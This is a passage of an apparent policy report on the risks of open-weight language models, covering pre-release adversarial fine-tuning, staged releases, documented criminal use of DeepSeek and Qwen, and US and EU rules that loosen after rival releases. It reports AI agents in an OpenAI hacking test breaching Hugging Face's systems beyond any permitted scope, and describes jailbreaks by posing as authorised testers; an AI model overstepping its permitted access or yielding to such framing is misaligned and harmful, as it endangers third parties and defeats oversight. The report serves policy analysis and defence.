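Before publishing an open-weight model, a developer can alter it as some users might later and test how dangerous the result is. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes how OpenAI did this with gpt-oss, training private versions to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The altered versions still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that had stayed below the company's threshold for high risk in both areas. Compared with open-weight models already available, gpt-oss might have added slightly to what people could do in biology but did not substantially advance the frontier. OpenAI used these findings in its decision to publish.

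Testing an altered version of an open-weight model shows the developer what it would be releasing, although it does not protect the model. Tests of refusals cannot show this because their results apply only while the weights remain unchanged. A deployment rule for open-weight models should therefore be based on the altered version. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) likewise gives special importance to expert attempts to break the safeguards of open-weight models, since attackers face few restrictions once they have the files.

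The same paper calls the methods for evaluating misuse immature and often opaque. Automated tests are easy to repeat but poorly imitate the back-and-forth of real misuse. Trials that compare people with and without access to a model give a more direct measure of how much it helps with misuse. In such a trial of an open-weight model, participants would ideally use the altered version.

OpenAI's approach also lets the developer decide how hard to try to make the model dangerous, and a company eager to publish its model has little reason to try very hard. A regulator could assign the test to an outside laboratory, but it would have to trust that laboratory with a deliberately dangerous model.

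The other weakness is in the comparison with existing open-weight models. Once DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot have published capable models, the next developer can truthfully say that its own release adds little risk, and the developer after that can say the same about a slightly stronger model. Many small increases can still add up to a large one. Members of a regime could avoid this with a fixed limit, such as a ban on publishing any model that, once altered, can take over a simulated company network. But this would hold back only the members' own developers while Chinese companies exceeded the limit.

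### Releasing in stages

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages, with a two-week delay that Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported on the day Z.ai announced it. Selected security partners had access before the weights came out. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, require organisations to register to use their most capable hacking models and have set no date for lifting the requirement, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

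The two-week delay gave the partners a short but real advantage, since they could use it to look for flaws in their own software. It did much less for the model's safeguards, judging by Anthropic's results a month after the weights came out. Z.ai had also announced the length of the delay in advance and kept to it. When a stage ends on a fixed date, a bad test result does not automatically stop the release.

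Özcan and colleagues propose a stricter version, in which a developer must show that the current stage of release is safe before opening a model further. Some models would stay restricted to vetted users indefinitely. Developers would lose the publicity and users that publication brings, so few companies are likely to adopt the scheme while competitors can publish without it.

### Do Chinese developers differ from others?

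Differences between open and closed models explain part of the Chinese companies' poor results. In *Quantifying CBRN Risk in Frontier Models*, Kumar, Birur and Baswa (2025) of the security company Enkrypt AI compared ten commercial models on 200 new questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and 180 from an existing test. Attempts to get a harmful answer succeeded 2% of the time with Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4 and 96% of the time with Mistral Small, an open-weight model from a French company.

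Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, an American open-weight model, also did badly in safety tests. Ubicloud's *AI Safety Study for DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6, and Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that the firm Superagent compared it, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 with Claude Opus 4.8, and that all three open-weight models did worse than Opus. Superagent attributed part of the gap to the reasoning that the models display before they answer, which may contain material that the final answer leaves out. Ubicloud, a cloud company, commissioned the study, which is a reason not to rely on it alone, but its findings agree with the result for Mistral.

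Western companies have also been careless about documentation. In mid-2025 Özcan and colleagues noted that Meta had released its most advanced open-weight models without a public assessment against its own safety framework. Mistral had published a framework for filtering users' inputs but no tests of dangerous abilities. A year later, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 without publishing a safety framework for it, and TechCrunch got no reply when it asked the company about the model.

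OpenAI is the main exception. It filtered gpt-oss's training data and tested altered versions of the model before release. In CAISI's 2025 evaluation, gpt-oss was also among the American models that resisted jailbreaking far better than DeepSeek's. A developer can therefore train strong refusals into an open-weight model, although it can't make them permanent.

Graham Webster of Stanford told reporters that China's rules target political content and social stability more than catastrophic misuse of hacking or biology, according to The Next Web. Those rules give Chinese companies a stronger reason to train their models to avoid forbidden political subjects than to refuse questions about viruses. This may help explain why, in CAISI's tests, all the Chinese models answered more biology questions than the American ones.

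Practice in China is changing, though. Shanghai AI Lab, a research institute, published its own tests of dangerous abilities in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). DeepSeek has reported safety results with its service-level filters switched off, Moonshot has filtered training data, and Z.ai delayed a release. Baptista and Chen quote the view that Chinese management of open-weight risks is becoming more sophisticated. GLM-5.2's better resistance to jailbreaks partly supports this view.

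The available studies can't show how much of the remaining gap is specific to Chinese models. Testers would have to put the same questions to Chinese, American and European open-weight models of similar ability, all without service-level filters, and then repeat the test on altered versions of the models, which none of these studies did.

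## The Hugging Face breach of July 2026 and the record of misuse

A model that seldom refuses requests is useful to both defenders and attackers of computer systems. In July 2026 Hugging Face used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in after American models refused. Hackers have also used Chinese models, mainly DeepSeek's, but often alongside closed American ones. It is seldom clear whether they ran the weights themselves.

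### How Hugging Face investigated the break-in

The intruders were OpenAI agents trying to solve a test of their hacking skills, for which the company had switched off some safeguards. OpenAI later reported that an internal research model carried out most of the intrusion and that GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved.

Hugging Face described the attack in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July before the company knew who was responsible. The agents uploaded a dataset that exploited two flaws in the upload-processing software, allowing them to run their own code on one of the company's machines. They then collected credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. They reached some internal datasets, but Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered any public models.

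The investigators wanted AI agents to work through a log of more than 17,000 events, reconstruct the timeline, list the credentials the intruders had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. They first sent the material to leading models through commercial APIs, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies the models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable.

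Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, whose weights had been public for about four weeks, on its own machines. The company says the analysis took hours instead of the usual days. Self-hosting also kept the log, and the credentials it referred to, inside the company, which a hosted model would not have done even if it had accepted every request.

Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, quotes two reactions. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, said that a team can't have its tools refuse to examine malicious code, or have its account flagged, in the middle of an attack. "Open models let us do that work without asking anyone's permission," he said. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, concluded that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without difficulty.

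Hugging Face is more cautious than Sacks in its own disclosure. It states that the episode is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models, and advises companies to choose and vet a model they can run themselves before an attack happens. That seems right, because a provider can't tell from a log of attack commands whether the sender is the victim or the attacker, but it can check a security team's identity in advance. Hanna Foerster, the Cambridge computer scientist, told Hall that some providers already give defensive researchers special access, though academics who study attacks find it much harder to get. Such access would deal with the refusals, but the victim of a break-in would still have to send stolen credentials to another company.

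The case is weaker evidence that defenders need Chinese models in particular. The disclosure doesn't mention any attempt to use an American open-weight model such as gpt-oss, which might have been capable of the same analysis.

### Documented attacks with Chinese models

The most detailed public account of an attack using a Chinese model comes from Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the account was published on 30 July 2026. A Chinese-speaking hacker in Zhuhai had connected a DeepSeek model to Hermes Agent, a free program that lets a model use a computer and receive instructions through the messaging app Telegram.

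In a session on 7 May, the hacker set a task and DeepSeek apparently did all the remaining work. It downloaded public attack code for Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, and found 84 installations using a search engine for internet-connected machines. One ran a vulnerable version, but its settings blocked the attack. DeepSeek then compared ten families of software and chose n8n, a program for automating office tasks, partly because the attack code for it was popular on GitHub. The search engine listed 25,209 n8n installations in China. DeepSeek sampled about 100, checked roughly 40 and found three running vulnerable versions, but none had the open upload form that the attack required.

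The hacker had more success working manually, stealing data from three organisations and running commands on 11 other systems with conventional scripts. Press accounts have conflated the manual and automated attacks. BigGo ファイナンス's *中国系国家ハッカー、DeepSeek AI活用で攻撃量が倍増＝研究者* (2026) says the autonomous agent targeted more than 460 systems, but Unit 42's figure includes both automated and manual attempts.

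The hacker used DeepSeek through the company's own API, so the company could in principle have noticed the attacks and closed the account. The hacker had also set up Qwen, GLM, Kimi and MiniMax models, used Anthropic's Claude Code only to test connections, and may have used OpenAI's Codex to develop attack code. OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had blocked requests that broke its rules, and that it had disabled an account it believed was linked to the campaign.

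The security firm CrowdStrike found four more groups using AI models in attacks, according to Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike* (2026), which relays a WIRED report. Between May and August 2026 they attacked targets including healthcare organisations in Argentina and government targets in Brazil and Colombia. They mostly used versions of Claude, along with versions of DeepSeek's open-weight models, and often got past the safeguards by presenting their attacks as authorised security testing. All four had found ways to let their campaigns run for long periods without supervision.

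The Taiwanese firm TeamT5 reported that Chinese state-affiliated groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI, according to Deccan Chronicle's *China's Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026). The groups used AI to scout targets, find flaws, and write malware and attack code. They liked DeepSeek's models for their performance, low cost and relatively weak restrictions on hacking, but also used ChatGPT and Claude Code where those were more useful, according to BigGo ファイナンス. TeamT5 couldn't always identify which model was used. The groups may also have had other reasons to attack more often, so AI may not account for the whole increase.

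An older case involves Qwen. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team described LAMEHUG, malware it linked to Fancy Bear, a hacking group run by Russian military intelligence. VPN Central's *Threat Actors Use AI Tools for 30-Minute Domain Compromise in 2025* says the malware queried a Qwen2.5 model on Hugging Face for help surveying the victim's computer and collecting documents. The malware then ran the commands the model supplied. Google's threat analysts, who call the malware PROMPTSTEAL, described it in November 2025 as the first they had seen querying a language model in live operations.

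| Case | Chinese model | What the model did | How the attacker ran it | Closed models used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMEHUG, 2025 | Qwen2.5 | Wrote commands to survey computers and collect documents | Hosted, through Hugging Face | None known |
| Unit 42, May 2026 | DeepSeek | Chose targets, fetched attack code and tried to break in | Hosted, through DeepSeek's API | Claude Code and possibly Codex, both little used |
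| CrowdStrike, May to August 2026 | DeepSeek | Helped run attacks | Unclear | Claude, for most of the work |
| TeamT5, August 2026 | DeepSeek and others | Scouting, finding flaws, writing malware and attack code | Unclear | ChatGPT and Claude Code |

### Why self-hosted misuse is hard to observe

Four cases are limited evidence, and none clearly involved an attacker running a Chinese model on their own machines. The lack of a clear example is little help in estimating how often this happens, because such use is hard for anyone to observe.

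The company that hosts a model is best placed to see how it is misused. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026, and could map in detail the techniques each had used. Z.ai has no such records for people who downloaded GLM-5.2. The law firm Mishcon de Reya points out that more sophisticated attackers may choose open models to avoid this monitoring. If so, records from hosted models underrepresent the most capable attackers.

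Victims can see even less about which model was used, because a command looks the same whichever model wrote it. Hugging Face had thousands of recorded actions and still couldn't tell whether a jailbroken hosted model or an open-weight one had attacked it. OpenAI supplied the answer after detecting unexpected behaviour in its own models and investigating. If a criminal had run the attack from downloaded weights, Hugging Face might never have identified the model.

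Researchers can also learn about a model from attackers' mistakes. All four groups that CrowdStrike studied had left their servers open to the internet. In Unit 42's case, the AI agent itself exposed the attack logs, target lists and API keys by starting a file server in the hacker's home directory. Attackers who secure their servers don't appear in such studies.

The lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that attackers are not using self-hosted models, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose attackers carried out 50 serious operations with such models in a year, and researchers had a 1% chance of identifying the model and its set-up in each. The chance that they would identify none of them is 0.99^50, or about 60%. The 1% is an assumption, but even at 5% the chance of identifying none would be about 8%.

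Open servers offer a somewhat fairer comparison between closed and open models than a provider's own records, because they don't depend on the provider's monitoring. The groups CrowdStrike described mostly used Claude, though they could have downloaded DeepSeek for free. Four careless groups are a very small sample, but they suggest that many criminals still choose the more capable model and use prompts to get past its safeguards.

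### The marginal-risk argument

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues set out the standard version of the marginal-risk argument in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They argue that showing someone could misuse an open-weight model isn't enough, because closed models, search engines and ordinary software may already allow the same harm.

Their framework has six steps. An analyst first specifies the threat, including who the attacker is and what resources they have. The analyst then describes the risk that already exists without open models, describes the defences already in place, assesses the evidence that open models increase the risk, considers how easily society could adapt its defences, and states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions. The team found that most earlier studies of misuse had left out some of these steps. It considered the added risk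 from automated searches for software flaws to be low at the time, and found stronger evidence of added harm from sexual images of real people made without their consent.

Hacking incidents since then mostly support the argument. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations run on Claude that did far more damage than DeepSeek did on its own in Unit 42's case. A Russian espionage operation targeted more than 20 organisations. It used AI agents to rewrite its malware whenever security software detected it, and took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency. Another group, which included two undergraduates at a Chinese university, targeted about 50 organisations. VentureBeat describes another breach carried out with Claude, which exposed Mexican taxpayers' records.

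Account bans don't always stop hackers. One hacktivist campaign ran for a month entirely on API keys stolen from Anthropic's customers. Without Chinese models, most of the hackers in these cases could probably have continued with American ones.

The hacker in Unit 42's case may be an exception. Unit 42 thinks the hacker settled on DeepSeek because the controls on Western models got in the way. If so, having a permissive alternative did make a difference. But the hacker relied on DeepSeek's lax hosted service, and a closed model with equally weak controls would have been just as useful. The published weights would matter if DeepSeek began to police its customers, since the hacker could then use the model through another host or run it on a rented server.

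Lawfare describes an attacker who gave Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 vague instructions and let them work out the technical details. The article argues that the same person could now get as much automation from Qwen 3.6 on a local machine, though nobody has shown that such an attack with Qwen 3.6 has taken place. If this is correct, the open-weight model adds no new kind of attack, but the attacker no longer risks a provider noticing and closing the account in the middle of a campaign.

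The marginal risk also changes as open-weight models improve. Anthropic's cases involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and it found no malicious hacking with its stronger Fable and Mythos models. It credits their safeguards, although limited access to Mythos probably also helped. GLM-5.2 had about the same hacking ability as Opus 4.6, so it gave criminals little they weren't already getting from Claude. GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview at writing attack code, and criminals had no comparable closed model they could easily misuse. Its marginal risk may therefore be much higher, but the four cases provide no evidence about it because Z.ai didn't publish its weights until the end of August.

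### Evidence that comes after the release

The most serious objection to demanding proof of harm before restricting a release is that nobody can withdraw the weights once the evidence arrives, as it eventually will for GLM-5.3. Unit 42 published its account twelve weeks after the session it describes, and could do so only because the hacker's agent had exposed the server. CrowdStrike published its findings in October, two to five months after the attacks. Z.ai and Moonshot released three large models in a similar period, between mid-June and the end of August.

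A developer that mistakenly delays a harmless model by three months deprives users of its benefits only for that time, but if it mistakenly publishes a dangerous one, attackers keep it. This is a good reason to hold back a model that might cause very serious harm, even when the evidence is incomplete.

But the objection can't settle the matter by itself, because it applies to every release, including harmless ones. Delay also harms defenders. If Z.ai had delayed GLM-5.2 by another six weeks, Hugging Face would have had to investigate with a weaker model. A sensible rule needs evidence gathered before release, such as tests of a deliberately altered version. Those tests fit Kapoor and colleagues' framework for assessing what a model would add to an attacker's abilities, which can be applied before anyone is harmed.

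### Restricting American developers alone

Ion Stoica objects to limits on American developers because, as Hall reports it, attackers elsewhere could still get comparable models. Z.ai and Moonshot don't need the US government's permission to publish, but the record of misuse supports only part of his argument. Attackers switch between models, and the hacker in Zhuhai had set up models from at least five Chinese developers. But so many of the documented attackers preferred Claude that better controls on it would obstruct a good number of them, at least until open-weight models are equally good. Stoica's argument is strongest for skilled and patient attackers, who can tolerate a slightly weaker model and gain the most from avoiding a provider's monitoring.

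The Hugging Face investigation illustrates Stoica's other worry, that a few companies will control the most powerful systems, because the providers' filters stopped a company from analysing an attack on its own computers. Governments can also cut off access. According to Forlini, the June 2026 export restriction on Fable 5 also covered Mythos 5 and followed reports that someone had got past Fable's safeguards on hacking. Customers can lose a hosted model this way through no fault of their own, which can't happen with weights they have already downloaded.

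Open-weight models can provide this protection without being the very best. GLM-5.2 was several months behind the best closed models in hacking when Hugging Face used it, but it was good enough to investigate an attack by one of OpenAI's most advanced models.

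## The 2025 US export rule on model weights and other rules tied to published models

In January 2025 the US Commerce Department restricted exports of the most advanced closed models' weights. The rule exempted open-weight models and was designed to cover fewer closed models as stronger open-weight ones appeared. The department never enforced the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026. But the EU's Code of Practice and several AI companies' safety policies contain similar clauses, which can loosen the rules for a US company when a Chinese developer releases a model.

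### What the US rule controlled

The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI diffusion rule, appeared in the Federal Register on 15 January 2025, five days before DeepSeek published R1. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, issued the rule and gave companies until 15 May to comply with most of it.

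Much of the rule dealt with chips. For weights, the Bureau added one entry, 4E091, to its list of controlled exports. The entry covered the weights of any model "trained utilizing 10^26 or more 'operations'". Operations are the calculations a computer performs during training. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that no existing model met the threshold.

The Bureau also explained how to count operations. Training a simple model with *N* weights on *D* tokens of text takes about 6*ND* operations. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B has 32 billion weights and was trained on about 36 trillion tokens, which gives 6.9 × 10^24 operations, or 7% of the threshold. The total included fine-tuning but not data collection.

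The rule had a provision for distillation. If more than a tenth of the training used unpublished data generated by a single other model, the developer had to count the operations spent generating that data toward the threshold. If the other model's weights were unpublished, the operations used to train it counted too. A company could therefore stay under the threshold more easily by distilling an open-weight model than a closed one.

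A company needed a licence to send controlled weights to any country, with an exception for companies based in the United States and 18 allies and partners, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan. These companies could store the weights in most of the world if the facility met certain security standards, but not in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The Bureau would normally refuse a licence to everyone else. It reasoned that a single theft could give a terrorist group permanent use of the model, and that nobody could then stop further copying.

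The control also applied to some models trained abroad. If a foreign company trained a closed model above the threshold on chips covered by American export rules, the same entry controlled its weights unless the company published them. On paper, the rule restricted a Chinese company's private transfer of such weights to a partner in Dubai but not their public release.

None of this restricted hosted access. A customer in India could still use the most advanced American model through an app or an API, because the Bureau wanted to control where the weights were rather than who used the model.

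### How published models raised the threshold

The Bureau exempted open-weight models because, as far as it knew, none had reached 10^26 operations, and because it judged that their benefits outweighed their risks "for now". It relied partly on a July 2024 report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), another Commerce agency. NTIA had treated closed models as a preview of what open-weight models could later do, and recommended audits especially for closed models more capable than the best open ones.

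Note 1 to entry 4E091 exempted published weights from the control. It also exempted models that others derived from them, unless the additional training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25% of a figure defined in Note 2, whichever was higher. The Bureau's introduction gives the first number as 2 × 10^25, but the binding text and the National Law Review's summary both give 2.5 × 10^25.

Note 2 tied the threshold for closed models to the best published one. It excluded any model trained with fewer operations than a developer would need to train a model "as capable [...] as the most advanced artificial intelligence model that has been 'published'". To find that number, experts would assume the most efficient published training methods and compare models on a combination of widely used benchmarks. The threshold was 10^26 operations or the resulting number, whichever was higher. Lawyers writing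 in the National Law Review said the threshold could float upwards.

Training methods improve, so matching a given model takes fewer operations over time, but under Note 2 the figure was not to decrease for that reason. Companies could apply the note themselves using official guidance or ask the Bureau for a ruling.

### A worked example

Suppose an American company has trained model A with 1.2 × 10^26 operations and keeps its weights private. It would need a licence to store a copy in an Indian company's data centre, and the Bureau would probably refuse.

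A Chinese company then publishes model B, which it trained with 3 × 10^26 operations. Before the threshold changes, experts have to estimate how many operations the best published methods would need to produce a model as good as B. If they estimate 2 × 10^26, that becomes the new threshold, even though B was trained with more.

| Model | Operations | Weights | Before B's release | After B's release |
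|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2 × 10^26 | Closed | Controlled | Not controlled |
| B | 3 × 10^26 | Published | Controlled if trained on chips under US rules | Not controlled |
| Another closed model | 2.5 × 10^26 | Closed | Controlled | Controlled |

Model A's developer can now send the weights to India without this licence and without meeting the rule's security standards, although export rules on sanctioned users still apply. A company can also do twice as much additional training on a published model as before, up to 5 × 10^25 operations (a quarter of 2 × 10^26), and keep the result private without falling under the control.

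The result in this example changes if the Chinese company trains its model efficiently and explains how. DeepSeek reported training V3, the model R1 is built on, on about 14.8 trillion tokens, with 37 billion parameters active at a time. By the Bureau's formula, that is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of the threshold, so R1 would not have moved the threshold. If a later DeepSeek model had matched model A with as little computation, A would still have needed a licence even though anyone could download an equally good model.

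That outcome contradicts the Bureau's stated aim of exempting closed models "less powerful than the most powerful open-weight model". The mismatch arises because Note 2 measured power by training operations, and Chinese developers, short of chips, have worked hard to use fewer of them. Experts also had to assume that a model was trained with published methods, so a developer that released its weights but kept an efficient method secret could have raised the threshold further than one that disclosed both.

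### Withdrawal and replacement

The Trump administration dropped the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. Jeffrey Kessler, the Bureau's head, told its enforcement staff not to apply it, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. The Bureau issued three guidance documents at the same time, all about advanced chips.

The rule remained legally in effect for another 18 months. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined the press release announcing the change. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) found that Commerce had only stopped enforcing the rule, which would remain in effect until the department formally repealed it. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reported that the Bureau of Industry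 and Security sent a final rule for White House review in February 2026 but withdrew it in March. eCFR's *License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA)* shows that the exception for allied companies, including its reference to entry 4E091, was still in the online regulations on 7 August.

The Bureau of Industry and Security repealed the 2025 rule in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the November rule that restricts Chinese companies' remote use of American chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the new rule's effective date as 19 November. The Bureau also added licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and tightened its rules for chip manufacturers. The Bureau's summary mentions no new control on model weights.

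Washington had therefore moved back from controlling finished models to controlling the hardware used to train them. Chip restrictions continue to apply after someone publishes a model. The government was still willing to restrict models, as its June 2026 action against Claude Fable 5 showed. That action presumably had a legal basis other than the diffusion rule, which Commerce says it never enforced.

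### The EU's exemption from guarding weights

Companies can choose to sign the AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under Commitment 6, signatories promise to protect their most advanced models against theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release. The promise does not apply if a model's capabilities are "inferior to the capabilities of at least one model" whose weights anyone can download. The promise also ends once a model's own weights are public.

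This clause is simpler than the American one and easier to trigger. It relies on a direct comparison of capabilities, so an efficiently trained DeepSeek model would count as much as one that cost more to train. It has no list of benchmarks and no minimum amount of computing. But Commitment 6 includes no method for comparing a model that is better at biology with one that is better at programming, and it doesn't name anyone to decide. The company would presumably make the first judgement and defend it if the AI Office asked.

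The exemption covers only weight security. Signatories still have to assess the model's risks and report on them, among other duties under the AI Act.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template for companies following the Code, written by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In the template, a model reaches the danger level for hacking when it succeeds half the time on problems that would take a median human expert eight hours. Before developing such a model, the company must secure its weights against most malicious attackers. Before releasing it, the company must also check the identity of users who want the advanced hacking abilities, monitor for misuse and filter harmful outputs. If another company then publishes the weights of a better model, the duty to protect against theft ends, but the checks on users stay.

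### Similar clauses in company policies

Some AI companies have gone further and reserved the right to relax safeguards on the hosted model itself. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 covers the case where a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. "We may adjust our requirements," the company wrote when it announced the policy. To do so, OpenAI must confirm the rival's release and judge that its own change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

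The last condition is weak when the rival has published its weights, because almost any working filter protects better than refusals that users can remove. The requirement to announce the change is more useful, because it lets outsiders challenge the decision.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* had a similar clause in its 2024 and 2025 versions. Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protection. The company reasoned that it would then add little to the risk, and promised in that case to press the US government for regulation. Either a published model or a poorly guarded closed one could trigger the clause. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy to separate what it would do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, which makes its strictest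 measures depend on competitors from the start.

Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework said that the company's adoption of its protections might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Meta's framework of the same month reserved the highest risk level for models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack, so a model would no longer qualify once someone published another with the same abilities. The lowest risk tier in DeepSeek's December 2026 release policy also depends on whether other published models have the same abilities.

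| Rule | What loosens it | What a company may then drop | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| US diffusion rule, 2025 | A published model that would take more than 10^26 operations to match | Export licences and storage standards for closed weights below the new threshold | The exporter, using official guidance, or the Bureau |
| EU Code of Practice, 2025 | A more capable model that anyone can download | Protection of the weights against theft and unauthorised release | Not stated in Commitment 6 |
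| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival's release of a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Some safeguards, after a public announcement | OpenAI |
| Anthropic, 2024 and 2025 versions | A rival at or near a dangerous level without equivalent protection | Some required safeguards | Anthropic |

### The case for loosening

The Bureau's basic argument for Note 2 was that anyone who wants an advanced model for an attack can download the best published one, so nobody has a reason to steal a worse one. Guarding the worse model costs money, and an export rule also means losing foreign customers. A rule that ignores published models also burdens only the companies that obey it, which makes it harder to keep a group of states together.

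Such a clause mainly helps companies that have fallen behind the best published model. Kimi K3.1 Pro caught up with Claude Fable 5.1's general ability in about two months. If the EU's exemption used that measure, any model slightly weaker than Fable 5.1 would have needed protection only until then. But a company that stays ahead always has a newer model to protect, and it will probably keep its older weights behind the same defences.

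The argument is mostly sound for weight security. Its main weakness is that a stolen model can be useful without being the best. A thief without a server big enough for Kimi K3 might prefer a slightly weaker closed model that runs on one chip. Stolen weights can also help a rival developer learn how the model works, which companies have commercial reasons to prevent, whatever the Code allows.

### The case against

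The most obvious objection is that the least careful developer sets the standard for everyone. In the worked example, the Chinese company frees model A from the American rule just by uploading model B's files. It doesn't have to test B, train it to refuse anything or belong to the regime, and no US official has to conclude that A is safe. Because the published weights cannot be recalled, the rule never tightens again.

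Overall comparisons can also hide differences in particular skills. Moonshot trained Kimi K3.1 Pro without hacking data. If a regulator compared models on a broad set of benchmarks, as Note 2 required, that model could still end the protection of a closed model with much more dangerous hacking skills. Members could largely fix this by comparing models on one dangerous skill at a time and lifting only the duties connected with that skill.

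Relaxing a hosted model's safeguards is harder to justify than relaxing the security of its weights. The argument that everything is already public works only if people who want to cause harm download the open-weight model, and the groups CrowdStrike studied mostly used Claude. If Anthropic had dropped its filters because DeepSeek had none, it would have helped attackers who had chosen not to switch.

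Critics have also attacked the American exemption for opposite reasons. *The Open-Weight Paradox* objects that it left most open-weight development outside the controls, which therefore applied only to a narrow class of models. Harithas (2025), writing for the think tank CSIS, worried that countries that were neither close allies nor adversaries might adopt open-weight models as "an escape hatch" from American control. Consistent with that concern, AI Singapore began building on Qwen later that year, though for its own reasons and after the administration had dropped the rule.

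### Whether anyone has used these clauses

The US clause was never applied because Commerce stopped enforcement before the compliance date. The threshold formally remained 10^26 until the repeal.

A company could use the European exemption to stop protecting an old model's weights without the public learning of it. Signatories describe their safety measures in reports to the AI Office but need to publish only summaries, and only "as necessary".

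The conditions in OpenAI's policy have plausibly been met. In February 2026 the company classified GPT-5.3-Codex as high-risk for hacking, and GLM-5.2 later roughly matched that model in AISI's tests of narrow hacking skills. Yet OpenAI and Anthropic kept their registration requirements for their most capable hacking models. Fear of lawsuits, regulators and bad publicity may restrain companies more than their own policies.

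The reasoning behind the clauses has had more influence than the clauses themselves. It contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish gpt-oss, and David Sacks applied it to government policy after the Hugging Face break-in. An official who accepts this reasoning can loosen a rule after a Chinese release even if the rule has no such clause.

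## The EU AI Act and open-weight models from outside the Union

The EU's AI Act is the closest existing example of a group of states applying shared rules to models that outside companies publish. Its duties for general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, took effect on 2 August 2025. They bind any company that puts such a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, has sole authority to enforce them, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026), so a Chinese company deals with one authority instead of 27. The Office's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reported that the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems but left this date unchanged.

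### The duties and the open-source exemption

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) generally treat a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and took more than 10^23 operations to train. DeepSeek's V3 (2024) took about 33 times that many.

The European Commission's *Article 53*, the official text as amended in July 2026, sets out four basic duties for model providers. They must keep technical documentation for the AI Office, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a policy to comply with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Article 53(2) waives the first two duties if the model has a free and open-source licence and the provider publishes its weights, architecture and instructions for use.

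A provider outside the EU must also appoint an authorised representative inside it before putting a model on the market. Under Article 54, the representative keeps the documentation for ten years and answers the AI Office's questions. If the provider breaks the rules, the representative must end the arrangement and inform the AI Office, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. Open-source models are also exempt from this requirement.

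None of these exemptions applies to a model that poses systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale dangers specific to the most capable models. Article 51 presumes such a risk when training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the withdrawn US export rule. The Commission can also designate a model trained with fewer operations as posing systemic risk if it is equally capable or influential.

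| Duty | Article | Ordinary model | Exempt open-source model | Systemic-risk model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | 53(1)(a) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for companies building on the model | 53(1)(b) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | 53(1)(c) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content | 53(1)(d) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EU representative, if based elsewhere | 54 | Yes | No | Yes |
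| Notifying the Commission | 52(1) | No | No | Yes |
| Testing, reducing risks, reporting incidents, cybersecurity | 55(1) | No | No | Yes |

The EU's method of counting operations favours distillation. A developer must count the computing it used to generate private training data, but not the computing used to train the model that generated the data. The US rule counted both if that model was closed. A Chinese company that distils a closed American model could therefore come close to its abilities and stay under the EU threshold, though the Commission could still designate the new model.

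### Applying the rules to Kimi K3

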